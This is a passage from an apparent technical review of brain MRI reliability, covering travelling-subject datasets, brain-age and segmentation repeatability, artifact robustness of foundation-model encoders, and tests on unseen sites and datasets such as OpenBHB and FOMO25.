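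Both versions of the ICC depend on how much the participants differ from each other. With the same two scanners but a variance between people of 1, the ICC for absolute agreement would be 1 / 3.33 = 0.30. A sample with a wide age range can therefore make a poor measurement look reliable, so it helps to report the error in years as well. The standard error of measurement (SEM) between scanners is the square root of the sum of the scanner and noise variances, here √2.33 = 1.53 years. Multiplying it by 1.96 × √2 gives the smallest detectable change, 4.2 years. Measurement error alone could explain a smaller difference between one person's readings on two scanners. The same arithmetic works for the volume of a brain region or any single number in an encoder's feature vector.

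### The ON-Harmony travelling subjects

Warrington, Torchi and colleagues (2025), in *A multi-site, multi-modal travelling-heads resource for brain MRI harmonisation*, describe a public dataset for comparing scans of the same people across scanners. ON-Harmony (Oxford-Nottingham Harmonisation) contains scans of 20 healthy volunteers, each of whom visited six of eight 3 T scanners. The eight scanners are spread across five imaging sites and include Siemens, Philips and GE machines. Nine volunteers also had five extra sessions on one of their scanners, for a total of 165 sessions across the dataset. Every session includes T1-weighted, T2-weighted, functional, diffusion and susceptibility-weighted MRI.

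The repeat sessions matter because two scans of the same person on one machine also differ slightly. Without them, a user would count this ordinary noise as a scanner effect. They also provide a realistic target for harmonisation, which should make scans from two scanners about as similar as scans from two sessions on the same scanner.

The ON-Harmony researchers followed the UK Biobank protocol but did not impose identical settings on every scanner, since that can reduce image quality. One GE scanner, the MR750, used a different T1-weighted sequence from the rest. *Contrastive Anatomy-Contrast Disentanglement* (2025) tested a harmonisation method on ON-Harmony and reported that the GE images were visually the most distinct. ON-Harmony therefore includes the kind of differences that arise when hospitals try to follow a common protocol. *Proceedings for the Inaugural Meeting of the International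 Society for Tractography* (2026) describes an extension that adds UK Biobank's own scanners.

The volunteers were between 18 and 55, with a mean age of 31.5, and the study excluded anyone with a neurological or psychiatric disorder. Users therefore cannot tell from these data whether a scanner distorts measurements of an 80-year-old's shrunken brain in the same way. The dataset also has no 1.5 T scans. The timing of the visits is a smaller problem. The pandemic stretched the first ten volunteers' visits over more than two years, while the second ten finished within six months, and the Philips scanners received software upgrades during the study.

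Other travelling cohorts are also small and healthy. *Cross-vendor reliability of functional and structural brain connectivity in a travelling cohort* reports on ten healthy adults, with a mean age of 27, who visited two scanners. The average ICC was 0.22 for functional connections and 0.43 for structural ones. The similarity between healthy young adults lowers the ICC, but it can't fully explain these values, because measurements also varied within the same person, by 62% of their average value for functional connections and 28% for structural ones.

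The software that processes the scans also affects reliability. *A resource for development and comparison of multimodal brain 3 T MRI* (Warrington, Ntata and colleagues, 2023) found that the choice of processing steps significantly changed how well scanners agreed on cortical and subcortical volumes in the first ten ON-Harmony volunteers. A reliability figure therefore applies to a scanner and a processing pipeline together.

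### Repeatability of brain age

*Repeatability and reproducibility of brain age estimates in multiple sclerosis* (Bos, van Nederpelt and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few travelling studies to include patients. Thirty people with multiple sclerosis (MS) and ten healthy controls each had six T1-weighted scans within four hours, two on each of three machines: a 3 T GE, a 3 T Siemens Vida and a 1.5 T Siemens Sola. Between the two scans on each machine, participants got up, walked a few steps and lay down again. Their brains could hardly change in four hours, so almost all the variation between scans of the same person was measurement error.

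The researchers ran three public brain-age models on the scans. BrainageR segments the brain into tissue types, then applies a statistical regression to the result. DeepBrainNet is a convolutional network that predicts an age from each of 80 slices and takes the median. The MIDI-model, also a convolutional network, processes the whole volume at once. The ICCs in the table measure absolute agreement between scans from the same scanner and consistency between scans from different scanners.

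| Model | ICC, same scanner | ICC, different scanners | Smallest detectable change, same scanner | Smallest detectable change, different scanners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| brainageR | 0.99 | above 0.93 | 2.1 years | 6.6 years |
| MIDI-model | above 0.94 | 0.88 or higher | 3.2 years | 5.6 years |
| DeepBrainNet | above 0.98 | 0.61 to 0.97 | 2.4 years | 22.7 years |

DeepBrainNet's age predictions were consistent between the two Siemens scanners (ICC 0.97), despite their different field strengths, but not between either of them and the GE scanner (0.63 and 0.61). It predicted lower ages from the GE scans, and subtracting a constant would not fully correct the difference. The ICC for consistency already ignores constant offsets, so the GE scanner must have shifted some people's predictions more than others'. The GE scanner also used a different T1-weighted sequence from the Siemens scanners,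 so the discrepancy could come from the vendor, the sequence or both.

BrainageR shows that a model can have a high ICC and still make large errors. Its ICC between scanners was above 0.93, yet a patient's predicted brain age would have to change by 6.6 years from one scanner to another before a clinician could rule out measurement error. The average difference between MS patients and controls was only 4.1 to 4.3 years with this model. A study can still detect a group difference of that size, because random errors partly cancel in an average, but only if both groups are scanned on the same mix of scanners. The between-scanner figures are rough because they come from only three scanners.

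The three models also gave different results on the same scans, with ICCs of 0.60 to 0.77 between models. Bos and colleagues conclude that keeping the same model appears to matter more than keeping the same scanner. The results for brainageR and the MIDI-model fit that conclusion, but for DeepBrainNet, changing from Siemens to GE was about as disruptive as changing the model.

Reliability can also vary across the brain. *Local Brain-Age* describes a model that predicts an age for every voxel. The median ICC was 0.98 for repeat scans of 20 people on one scanner and 0.76 for 11 people scanned on both a Siemens and a Philips machine. Agreement between scanners was better in the prefrontal cortex than in the brainstem and cerebellum.

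### Repeatability of segmentation

Researchers segment brain scans, or outline the anatomical structures in them, to measure the structures' volumes. *Benchmarking the Reproducibility of Brain Tissue Segmentation Across MRI Scanners* (Kondrateva, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) compared two deep-learning segmentation tools, FastSurfer and SynthSeg, on scans from one person followed for 17 years and from a group of people scanned repeatedly at nine sites. SynthSeg's developers trained it on synthetic images with random contrasts so that it would work on images from unfamiliar scanners.

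The volumes of small structures, such as the amygdala, varied by up to 7–8% even under controlled conditions. Kondrateva and colleagues therefore ask whether researchers can reliably detect changes of 5–10% over time in regions smaller than 2 millilitres. Researchers probably can't if they measure a person only once before and once after a change of scanner. Discarding scans with poor surface agreement removed outliers and kept most of the data. The way software aligns and resamples the images added smaller errors.

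An earlier version of the study, *Benchmarking the Reproducibility of Brain MRI Segmentation Across Scanners and Time* (2025), reports that SynthSeg's volumes for structures below the cortex varied by 3.1% on average and by 15–20% at worst across 73 sessions of the person followed for 17 years. Some of this variation may be due to ageing. The left hippocampus averaged 5.12 cm³ with FastSurfer and 4.58 cm³ with SynthSeg, while the spread across scans was 0.12 cm³ for both. The gap between the tools was more than four times that spread, so a study that changes software midway may introduce a larger error than one that changes scanner.

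A difference in pulse sequence alone can make some volumes unusable. *An evaluation of image-based and statistical techniques for harmonizing brain volume measurements* compared volumes from two T1-weighted sequences in 27 people. Before harmonisation, the average ICC was 0.82, but the ICCs of individual regions ranged from 0.05, for cerebellar white matter, to nearly 1. Because the average can hide such low values, anyone who relies on particular regions should check the ICCs of those regions.

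### Simulated artifacts

Travelling subjects show the combined effect of all the differences between two scanners, while simulation can isolate one cause at a time and needs no volunteers. *Do 3D Medical Foundation Models See Through MRI Artifacts?* (Mielcarz, Klaaby and Mehdipour Ghazi, 2026) used simulation to test five frozen encoders. The data came from 95 people with brain tumours in BraTS-Africa, a collection of routine scans from 1.5 T machines at six Nigerian centres. Each person had T1-weighted images with and without contrast agent, a T2-weighted image and a FLAIR image. The study applied seven artifacts, each at five settings, to these 380 images, producing 13,300 altered ones.

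Three of the artifacts alter k-space, the form in which a scanner records its data. Each point in k-space gives the strength of one wave pattern across the image, and a Fourier transform adds up the patterns to form it. An error at one point therefore affects the entire image. The other four artifacts change the voxels directly.

| Artifact | What the simulation does | Range of settings |
|---|---|---|
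| K-space spikes | Adds large values at two points, which causes stripes | 0.45 to 1.05 times the largest k-space value |
| Ghosting | Weakens every third line of k-space, which causes displaced copies of the head | Lines multiplied by 0.70 to 0.45 |
| Gibbs ringing | Deletes the outer part of k-space, which causes ripples near edges and loss of detail | 169 to 107 points kept along one axis |
| Rician noise | Adds random noise like that of a real MR signal | 7% to 15% of the intensity range |
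| Gaussian blur | Averages neighbouring voxels | Kernel width of 0.6 to 1.4 voxels |
| Bias field | Darkens the image away from its centre | Farthest corners keep 55% to 0% of their brightness |
| Gamma contrast | Raises each intensity, scaled from 0 to 1, to a power | Powers of 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.75 and 2.0 |

The five encoders differ in architecture, training data and training method.

| Encoder | Architecture | Training data | Length of feature vector |
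|---|---|---|---|
| 3DINO | Vision transformer (large) | About 100,000 MRI, CT and PET volumes of many organs | 1,024 |
| BrainIAC | Vision transformer | 32,015 brain MRI scans | 768 |
| BrainFM | Convolutional network | About 7,800 real brain images, plus synthetic ones | 2,048 |
| NeuroVFM | Vision transformer | 5.24 million clinical MRI and CT volumes | 768 |
| Neuro-SimCLR | Convolutional network (ResNet-18) | 44,958 brain MRI scans | 512 |

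BrainIAC and Neuro-SimCLR learned by contrastive training, in which the network receives two altered versions of each scan and learns to give them similar features, and to give different scans different features. 3DINO learned by self-distillation, in which a network learns to match the output of a slowly changing copy of itself that receives a different view of the same image. NeuroVFM learned to predict the features of hidden regions from the visible ones. BrainFM trained on several tasks at once, including segmentation, image synthesis and estimation of the bias field. Mass General Brigham's *AI Tool Predicts Brain Age, Cancer Survival, and Other Disease Signals* reports nearly 49,000 scans for BrainIAC, but this larger figure includes data for later tasks and testing.

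### Measuring how features move

Mielcarz and colleagues compared the features of clean and altered images with two measures. Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the arrangement of a group of scans in feature space before and after the change. Let X hold the clean features, one scan per row, and Y the features of the altered images in the same order, with the average row subtracted from each. Then

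CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. A value of 1 means that the scans keep their arrangement relative to each other. Rotating or uniformly enlarging the whole arrangement does not lower it.

RankMe estimates how many directions the features effectively use. The singular values of the feature matrix measure how far the scans spread along each independent direction. If pⱼ is the jth singular value divided by the sum of all of them, then RankMe = exp(−Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ). Equal spread along ten directions gives 10, and a single dominant direction gives a value near 1.

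An example with four people and two features shows why an artifact can change one measure and not the other:

| | Clean | A and C exchange places | Second feature lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Person B | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| Person C | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Person D | (0, −1) | (0, −1) | (0, 0) |
| CKA with clean | 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| RankMe | 2 | 2 | 1 |

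Losing a feature halves RankMe, but swapping A and C leaves it at 2 because the cloud of points is unchanged. After the swap, a classifier trained on clean scans would mistake A for C.

The artifacts mostly rearranged the model's representations of the scans while leaving them spread along about as many directions. Blur, bias field, spikes and ghosting often lowered CKA substantially but hardly changed RankMe, so a developer who monitored only RankMe would have missed several of the worst failures.

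### Which encoders were stable

3DINO was the most stable encoder overall. On T1-weighted images, its CKA stayed high under noise, blur, gamma changes, ghosting and ringing, and declined gradually under spikes and strong bias fields. NeuroVFM was also robust to most artifacts but was highly sensitive to spikes. Neuro-SimCLR was more robust to ghosting and ringing than to noise, bias fields or spikes. BrainFM was fairly stable under mild artifacts but became less so as blur, bias field, ghosting and ringing grew stronger. BrainIAC was the most sensitive, with low CKA for most artifacts and values close to zero for artifacts created in k-space. Results were broadly similar for the other three image types.

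Specialising in brain MRI therefore did not guarantee robustness, and neither did contrastive training, since BrainIAC and Neuro-SimCLR both use it and behaved differently. The experiment cannot identify what made 3DINO stable, because the encoders differ in many ways at once, including how they prepare a scan. BrainIAC, for example, rescales intensities using only the non-zero voxels, so artifacts that add faint signal to an empty background could change the brightness of the whole brain before the network receives it. For BrainFM, some sensitivity may even be useful, because a network must represent the bias field to estimate it.

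The scanner can also remain detectable in the features when CKA is high. Suppose an artifact adds 5 to the first feature of every scan. CKA stays at 1 because it subtracts the average, but a linear probe could separate clean from altered scans perfectly. NeuroVFM seems to behave somewhat like this. Its CKA was high for several artifacts, but the altered scans formed distinct groups in a two-dimensional map of its features. A shift like this might also help explain why 3DINO was the most stable encoder here, even though the source dataset was easiest to identify from its features in the test by Luu and Tuchinov. Anyone choosing an encoder should therefore run a site probe as well as CKA.

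Changes in the features did not reliably predict segmentation errors. Mielcarz and colleagues ran TumorSynth, an independent segmentation model, on the same images and compared its outlines before and after each artifact. They measured overlap with the Dice score, which is 1 when two outlines coincide. Ghosting reduced overlap the most, with Dice falling from 0.79 at the mildest setting to 0.69 at the strongest, though it had little effect on the features of 3DINO, NeuroVFM and Neuro-SimCLR. Spikes strongly changed the features of four encoders but harmed segmentation only moderately. TumorSynth does not use any of the five encoders, so these scores do not measure how a classifier built on them would perform.

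Quality control may not catch such artifacts. *Automatic detection of simulated artifacts on T1w magnetic resonance images* (2026) added blur, ghosting, motion and noise at ten levels to 1,000 good scans and compared methods for detecting these artifacts. It scored the methods by Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), on which guessing scores 0. Deep-learning detectors scored 0.83 to 0.97. Methods based on standard image-quality measurements scored at most 0.15 on subtle ghosting and noise.

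Simulated artifacts only approximate the differences between real scanners. Mielcarz and colleagues' simulated ghosting does not model head motion, and their gamma change alters a tissue's brightness according to its original intensity, whereas changing TR or TE alters it according to the tissue's T1 and T2. They chose the settings by eye and applied one artifact at a time, but real scanners differ in contrast, noise, sharpness and geometry at once. The results are most useful for finding an encoder's weaknesses and cannot predict how much its features will shift at a particular hospital.

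In *Site effects persist in MRI foundation models*, Navarro, Aja-Fernández and colleagues (2026) used data from real sites and found that the features of BrainIAC, the least stable of the five, carry residual site information. In their summary in ISMRM's *Foundation Models* (2026), a conference session programme, they suggest training encoders with varied intensity and contrast to make the features less dependent on site. A developer can measure how large the residual site information is compared with the differences between people by passing the ON-Harmony scans through an encoder and calculating an ICC for each feature.

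## Testing a model on datasets it was not trained on

Measuring a model's accuracy at a new hospital requires labelled scans from a site that contributed nothing to training. A site probe can reveal scanner information in the model's features, and travelling subjects can show how much those features change between scanners, but neither method measures accuracy at a new site. Developers differ in how strictly they keep test sites out of training.

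### Choosing what to hold out

Suppose a developer has dementia scans from several studies, each run at several sites. The table lists four ways to set aside some of these scans for testing.

| Split | What is new in the test data | What a good score can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Random, by scan | Only the images | Recognition of individual people, and any site shortcut |
| Random, by person | The people | Any site shortcut |
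| Held-out site | The people and the scanner | Dependence on the study's common protocol, recruitment rules and diagnostic criteria |
| Held-out dataset | All of these, and often the definition of the label | Overlap with pretraining data, or a lucky choice of dataset |

As with a site probe, all of a person's scans should be on the same side of the split between training and test data. *Frozen Brain MRI Foundation Model Representations Generalize Across Clinical Tasks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used ADNI data with 2,182 scans of 382 people, whose diagnoses hardly change between visits. A model that recognises a person's brain can therefore repeat the diagnosis it learned from another visit. If a random 20% of scans go into the test set, someone with six scans has a 74% chance of having scans on both sides. If one of their scans is in the test set, there is only a 0.03% chance (0.2⁵)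 that none of the other five is in the training set. Wu and colleagues therefore split the data by person.

Preprocessing can also leak information from the test data. Many pipelines rescale each feature by its mean and spread, or reduce the features to their main directions of variation (principal component analysis, PCA). If the developer calculates these quantities from all the scans before splitting them, the test data influence the model. The leak is worst when the step uses labels, for example to select the features that best separate patients from controls. A step without labels can still make scans from a new site look more like the training data than they would in practice. In their tests on unseen datasets, Luu and Tuchinov recalculated the rescaling and the PCA from the training datasets for every split. A developer can legitimately use unlabelled scans from the new hospital if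 the hospital can supply them before the model goes into service, but should then report the result as adaptation to that hospital.

A held-out site from the same study is a milder test than a hospital outside it. ADNI's sites, for instance, share an optimised protocol and the same entry criteria, and an outside hospital has neither. A held-out dataset is more realistic, but it differs from the training data in so many ways that it is hard to tell what caused a failure. The same people can also appear in two public datasets under different names, and a foundation model may have been pretrained on the held-out dataset. A single held-out dataset may happen to be easy or hard. Leave-one-dataset-out testing reduces this problem by testing on each dataset in turn after training on all the others.

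### The OpenBHB challenge

OpenBHB is a public collection of T1-weighted scans of healthy people from many sites. baobablab's *Age prediction with site-effect removal* describes a challenge that uses it to test models on both familiar and unfamiliar sites. A participant submits an encoder that turns each scan into fewer than 10,000 numbers. The organisers train linear probes on the features of the public scans and apply them to private ones, which gives three results:

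- the error in predicted age for new people from the training sites (the internal test),
- the error in predicted age for people from other sites (the external test), and
- the balanced accuracy of site prediction on the internal test.

The input can be a lightly processed ("quasi-raw") image, a map of grey-matter volume, or a set of measurements of the cortical surface. The organisers trained three convolutional networks to predict age without trying to remove site effects. The table gives MAEs in years.

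| Input | Network | Error, training sites | Error, other sites | Site accuracy | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey-matter map | DenseNet | 2.55 | 7.13 | 8.0% | 3.34 |
| Grey-matter map | ResNet | 2.67 | 4.18 | 6.7% | 1.86 |
| Grey-matter map | AlexNet | 2.72 | 4.66 | 8.3% | 2.21 |
| Quasi-raw | DenseNet | 2.48 | 2.92 | 15.2% | 1.66 |
| Quasi-raw | ResNet | 2.60 | 2.85 | 7.6% | 1.31 |
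| Quasi-raw | AlexNet | 2.96 | 3.65 | 16.2% | 2.11 |

On grey-matter maps, DenseNet had the lowest error at the training sites and by far the highest at other sites, so a developer who tested only on the training sites would choose it. The accuracies for predicting site from a model's features are low but above chance, which is only a percent or two with dozens of sites. They are a poor guide to performance at new sites. With quasi-raw images instead of grey-matter maps, DenseNet's features predicted site almost twice as accurately, but its error at new sites was less than half as large.

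The challenge page gives the combined score, for which lower is better, as

L = BAcc^0.3 × MAE_ext + (1/N)^0.3 × MAE_int,

where BAcc is the balanced accuracy for site, N the number of sites, and MAE_ext and MAE_int the errors on the external and internal tests. The published scores equal the first term alone. For the top entry, with a site accuracy of 0.052 and an external error of 3.564 years, 0.052^0.3 × 3.564 = 1.468, which is exactly its listed score. The exponent makes site accuracy count for less than age error, since halving the site accuracy lowers the first term by 19% and halving the age error lowers it by 50%.

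Even so, a model can do well on this score by discarding information. The entry ranked 37th out of 92 had a site accuracy of 1.6%, but its age errors were 8.7 years on the training sites and 7.3 on the others. The entry ranked 50th had age errors of 2.6 and 4.0 years and a site accuracy of 14.5%. Most users who want to predict age would prefer the lower-ranked model, so they would do better to compare the three results separately. The July 2022 ranking also reflects little competition, because a single team submitted 91 of the 92 entries. The best of so many attempts is likely to score a little better on the test data than it would on fresh data.

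### One bad site behind a good average

An average over external sites can hide a failure at one of them. Mager and Hansen (2026) present COJEPA in *Contrastive Joint-Embedding Prediction for Representation Learning in Structural MRI*. COJEPA is an encoder that learns to predict the features of hidden brain regions and, through an added contrastive loss, to tell people apart. They pretrained it on scans of 2,286 healthy people from two American cohorts, then trained a linear probe for age on 3,227 OpenBHB scans and tested it on 395 scans from six other sites. The table gives the error in years with the encoder frozen and the probe trained on either 5% or all of the labelled scans.

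| Site | Field strength | People | Error, 5% of labels | Error, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3 T | 20 | 4.48 | 3.87 |
| 19 | 3 T | 32 | 4.99 | 4.25 |
| 36 | 1.5 T | 56 | 11.92 | 12.55 |
| 41 | 3 T | 103 | 3.65 | 3.16 |
| 55 | 3 T | 166 | 4.31 | 3.52 |
| 64 | 3 T | 18 | 5.06 | 5.43 |

Mager and Hansen's main result covers only the 3 T sites, which they chose to match the field strength of the pretraining scans. The average error at these sites was 3.60 years with the encoder frozen and 2.55 years after they trained the whole network for the task. Including site 36 raises the frozen encoder's average error to 4.87 years. Adding labelled scans from other sites did not reduce the error at site 36, and for a version of the encoder that used only the contrastive loss, it increased the error there from 9.0 to 13.6 years.

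Field strength is the most obvious possible cause of the error, and Mager and Hansen call for further study of it. But only one site used 1.5 T, and they don't report which dataset it belongs to or how old its participants are. If those participants are much older or younger than most of the training group, age could account for part of the error.

### Seventeen datasets and eight sets of features

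Luu and Tuchinov, whose dataset probes were described earlier, ran the largest of these tests for structural MRI, using 17 public datasets. To learn why frozen features fail on new datasets, they needed a label that the features clearly contain. They chose the type of scan: T1-weighted, T1-weighted with contrast agent, T2-weighted or FLAIR. Every dataset has this label, and a radiologist can tell the types apart at a glance. Diagnosis was unsuitable because few of the datasets share a disease.

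The 4,167 volumes came from studies of tumours, multiple sclerosis, stroke, epilepsy, neurodegenerative disease and healthy adults, with at most about 300 from each dataset. Luu and Tuchinov examined the closest matches between datasets and found no evidence that anyone appeared in more than one. They trained a linear probe on 16 datasets at a time and tested it on the 17th. The main result is the average balanced accuracy over the ten datasets that contain more than one scan type.

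They compared eight sets of features. Two are the simple image statistics and the untrained convolutional network from their dataset probes. The other six come from pretrained models. MedicalNet was trained to segment MRI and CT scans, and SwinUNETR was trained on unlabelled CT scans. BrainIAC and BrainFM are the brain-specific foundation models described earlier. 3DINO and SAM-Med3D are the two broadly pretrained models. SAM-Med3D is a vision transformer trained on about 22,000 CT and MRI volumes to outline whatever structure a user points to. They also used the features to predict sex in the same way, on ten datasets that record it.

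| Features | Scan type, within a dataset | Scan type, unseen dataset | Sex, unseen dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image statistics | 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Untrained network | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| MedicalNet | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| SwinUNETR | 0.91 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| BrainIAC | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| BrainFM | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 3DINO | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| SAM-Med3D | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

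Chance accuracy is 0.25 for scan type and 0.50 for sex. Within a dataset, all eight sets of features identified the scan type well. On an unseen dataset, most got only about half right, even though scan type is far easier to identify than any diagnosis. 3DINO and SAM-Med3D did much better, but an error rate near 30% is still too high for sorting scans automatically. On the seven datasets with a single scan type, 3DINO was right 97% of the time. But six of these contain only ordinary T1-weighted scans, so any probe that tends to predict T1-weighted will score well on them.

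### Three possible causes

Luu and Tuchinov considered three explanations for the failure. The features might encode the source dataset so strongly that the probe relies on it. Each dataset's features might be shifted as a whole, so the probe's boundary falls in the wrong place. Or the direction in feature space that separates, say, T1-weighted from T2-weighted scans might differ between datasets.

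The source dataset was easiest to identify from 3DINO's features, and these features also transferred best, which is evidence against the first explanation. To distinguish between the other two, Luu and Tuchinov used a centring test, subtracting each dataset's average feature vector before training and testing the probe. This removes a shift between datasets but cannot correct a difference in direction.

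A two-feature example shows the difference. In the training data, T1-weighted scans lie around the point (1, 0) and T2-weighted scans around (−1, 0), with a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction. The best linear probe uses only the first feature and classifies a scan as T1-weighted when that feature is above zero. The table shows the results of applying this probe to the training data and to four new datasets with the same spread.

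| Dataset | Mean of T1 scans | Mean of T2 scans | Accuracy | Accuracy after centring | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | 98% | 98% | – |
| Shifted | (4, 0) | (2, 0) | 50% | 98% | 1 |
| Rotated by 90° | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Rotated by 60° | (0.5, 0.87) | (−0.5, −0.87) | 84% | 84% | 0.5 |
| Classes closer together | (0.25, 0) | (−0.25, 0) | 69% | 69% | 1 |

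In the shifted dataset, the first feature is above zero for nearly every scan, so the probe classifies them all as T1. Subtracting the average, (3, 0), moves the two groups back to where they were in the training data. The dataset rotated by 90° is already centred on zero, so subtracting its average does nothing. Its scan types differ only in the second feature, which the probe does not use. A new probe trained on the rotated dataset would reach 98% accuracy, so accuracy within a dataset can be high even when a probe trained on another dataset fails on it.

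The last column of the example is the direction-consistency score. For dataset d and scan type m, let μ(d,m) be the average feature vector, and let c(d) be the average of these vectors over the scan types in the dataset. The offset

o(d,m) = μ(d,m) − c(d)

gives the direction in which scan type m differs from the rest of its dataset. The score for a held-out dataset is the cosine of the angle between its offset and the average offset in the training datasets, averaged over the scan types it contains. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle and −1 the opposite direction.

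### What the centring and consistency tests found

For scan type, centring did not significantly change transfer for any set of features. Most lost a little accuracy, while 3DINO gained 0.06, which could be chance with only ten test datasets. Even without a site effect, a dataset made up mostly of FLAIR scans has a different average from one made up mostly of T1-weighted scans, so Luu and Tuchinov repeated the test with c(d), which gives every scan type equal weight. The results were within 0.01 of those from the first test, but this version needs the labels of the held-out dataset, so nobody could use it on a new hospital's unlabelled scans.

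Direction consistency correlated with accuracy on held-out datasets, with a rank correlation of 0.60 over 110 combinations of features and datasets, including three control versions of the encoders. The average correlation within individual encoders was 0.57, so the score helps predict which datasets a given encoder will fail on. Some correlation is unavoidable, because the score uses the held-out dataset's labels and the probe depends on the same directions. Consistency measured only among the training datasets is more persuasive evidence, and it also correlated with how well the 11 encoders and controls transferred to unseen data (correlation 0.69, p = 0.02). A developer can calculate this version before seeing any scans from the new hospital.

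High consistency does not guarantee high accuracy on unseen datasets. In the last row of the example, BrainIAC's consistency score was 0.46, close to 3DINO's 0.45 and SAM-Med3D's 0.48, but its accuracy on unseen datasets was only 0.50. BrainIAC separates scan types in similar directions across datasets, but the separation is small relative to the scatter within each type.

For sex, consistency again correlated with transfer, but more weakly, at 0.42. Centring raised the accuracy of the simple image statistics from 0.51 to 0.61, so a shift caused part of their failure. It changed the accuracy of the two broadly pretrained models by at most 0.02. 3DINO also lost its advantage, scoring within 0.01 of the untrained network. Broad pretraining may help an encoder represent overall image contrast consistently across datasets without doing the same for the subtler anatomy that most diagnoses depend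 on.

Luu and Tuchinov also developed a score that warns when a probe may fail on a new, unlabeled dataset. They sort the dataset's features into as many clusters as there are scan types, match each cluster to the most similar training offset, and average the cosine similarities. Within an encoder, this score's correlation with accuracy across held-out datasets averaged 0.37, compared with 0.03 for the probe's confidence, a common warning sign. A probe can therefore be as confident on datasets where it fails as on those where it succeeds. If the hospital can label even a few scans, checking accuracy on those is more direct.

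### Why 3DINO and SAM-Med3D did better

Both broadly pretrained models outperformed the untrained network on all ten held-out datasets, by an average of 0.23 and 0.20. BrainIAC and BrainFM did not significantly outperform the untrained network. Luu and Tuchinov checked several other explanations for the gap.

Architecture does not explain the advantage, since 3DINO's network scored only 0.50 with random weights. The absence of skulls from BrainIAC's and BrainFM's pretraining images does not explain it either, since these two models scored 0.55 and 0.64 on the five multi-type datasets without skulls, compared with 0.81 for 3DINO and 0.75 for SAM-Med3D. The advantage also remained without UPENN-GBM, a tumour dataset that may have been part of a model's pretraining.

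Intensity scaling did affect accuracy. 3DINO normally receives images scaled between a low and a high percentile of their intensities. When Luu and Tuchinov instead subtracted the mean and divided by the standard deviation, its accuracy fell from 0.72 to 0.62. Switching MedicalNet to percentile scaling raised its accuracy from 0.44 to 0.60, above both brain-specific models. Changing the scaling takes only a few lines of code, so it is worth trying before replacing an encoder.

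The remaining advantage probably comes from the variety of the pretraining data, as Luu and Tuchinov suggest. This is still a hypothesis, because each group has only two models and there are many other differences between them. Their results apply to frozen features with a linear probe, so training the whole encoder could give a different ranking.

### FOMO25: from India and Boston to Denmark

*Towards Brain MRI Foundation Models for the Clinic* (Munk, Cerri and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the FOMO25 challenge, which tested encoders that teams could retrain as they wished. Sixteen teams entered 19 foundation models. In the Method Track, they could pretrain only on FOMO60K, a collection of 60,529 scans from 16 public sources, and in the Open Track they could use any data. They then used very few labelled examples to adapt the models to three tasks: detecting infarcts (tissue that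 has died from lack of blood), outlining meningiomas (tumours of the brain's lining) and predicting age. The labelled scans came from Indian hospitals for the first two tasks and from Boston for the third. All the test scans came from routine care in Danish hospitals.

For each task, Munk and colleagues also trained two baselines without pretraining, one on the same foreign scans the teams used and one on Danish scans. The table reports infarct detection as the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

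| | Infarcts (AUC) | Meningiomas (Dice) | Age (MAE, years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign training cases | 21 | 23 | 200 |
| Danish training cases | 80 | 25 | 200 |
| Danish test cases | 320 | 107 | 800 |
| Baseline, foreign cases | 0.58 | 0.09 | 16.79 |
| Baseline, Danish cases | 0.68 | 0.24 | 13.05 |
| Best Method Track model, foreign cases | 0.79 | 0.26 | 10.96 |

The two age baselines trained on the same number of cases, so the 3.7-year difference between them shows roughly how much worse a model does when trained on data from another country. That difference reflects the people scanned as well as the scanners. The best pretrained models more than made up for it, beating the Danish baseline on every task. Of the 19 models, 16 ranked above the baseline trained on foreign cases.

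This is good evidence that pretraining helps when labels are scarce, but the comparison with the Danish baseline makes the foundation models look better than they are, for two reasons. First, the last row combines three different models, each the best of ten at its task. The best model for infarcts had a Dice score of 0.003 on meningiomas and an age error of 17.6 years. Only one model, FOMO2JOMO, was significantly better than the Danish baseline across all tasks. Second, teams could submit to a Danish validation set as often as they liked, and submitted 322 times in total. They did not train on Danish scans, but they could use the Danish scores to guide their choices, and a hospital without labelled scans could not provide such scores.

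None of these results is good enough for clinical use. A segmentation with an overlap of 0.26 misses most of the tumour or includes a lot of healthy tissue. An age error of 11 years is far above those on OpenBHB, partly because the clinical scans are harder and there are few labelled examples. The lowest age error in the challenge was 6.80 years, from an Open Track entry that Munk and colleagues cite as evidence for supervised learning on large labelled datasets.

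Models that learned to fill in hidden parts of the image tended to do better at segmentation, and those that combined this with contrastive training did better at classification. Larger encoders and longer training helped little. Because every team chose its own way of adapting its model, and each kind of task appeared only once, these patterns are hypotheses for further experiments to test.

### When the classifier trains on the test dataset

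Wu and colleagues say in their paper's title that frozen features generalise across clinical tasks, which seems to contradict Luu and Tuchinov. The paper's model, BrainDINO, is a vision transformer trained by self-distillation on 6.6 million two-dimensional slices from about 51,000 volumes in 20 datasets. It represents a whole scan by averaging the features of 128 slices. With the encoder frozen, Wu and colleagues trained small task-specific networks on its features and compared BrainDINO with four other encoders, including BrainIAC.

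BrainDINO, which was pretrained without any ADNI scans, separated ADNI participants with Alzheimer's disease from healthy ones with an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.73 for BrainIAC. It also did better than BrainIAC at identifying autism in ABIDE (AUC 0.75 versus 0.66) and predicting brain age (an error of 5.5 versus 19.4 years). Training the entire encoder reduced the age error to 3.3 years but gave no clear benefit for the ADNI tasks or tumour segmentation.

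The contradiction mostly disappears when one compares what each study held out.

| Study | Trains the final predictor on | Tests it on |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Part of a cohort or pooled cohorts | Other people from the same cohorts |
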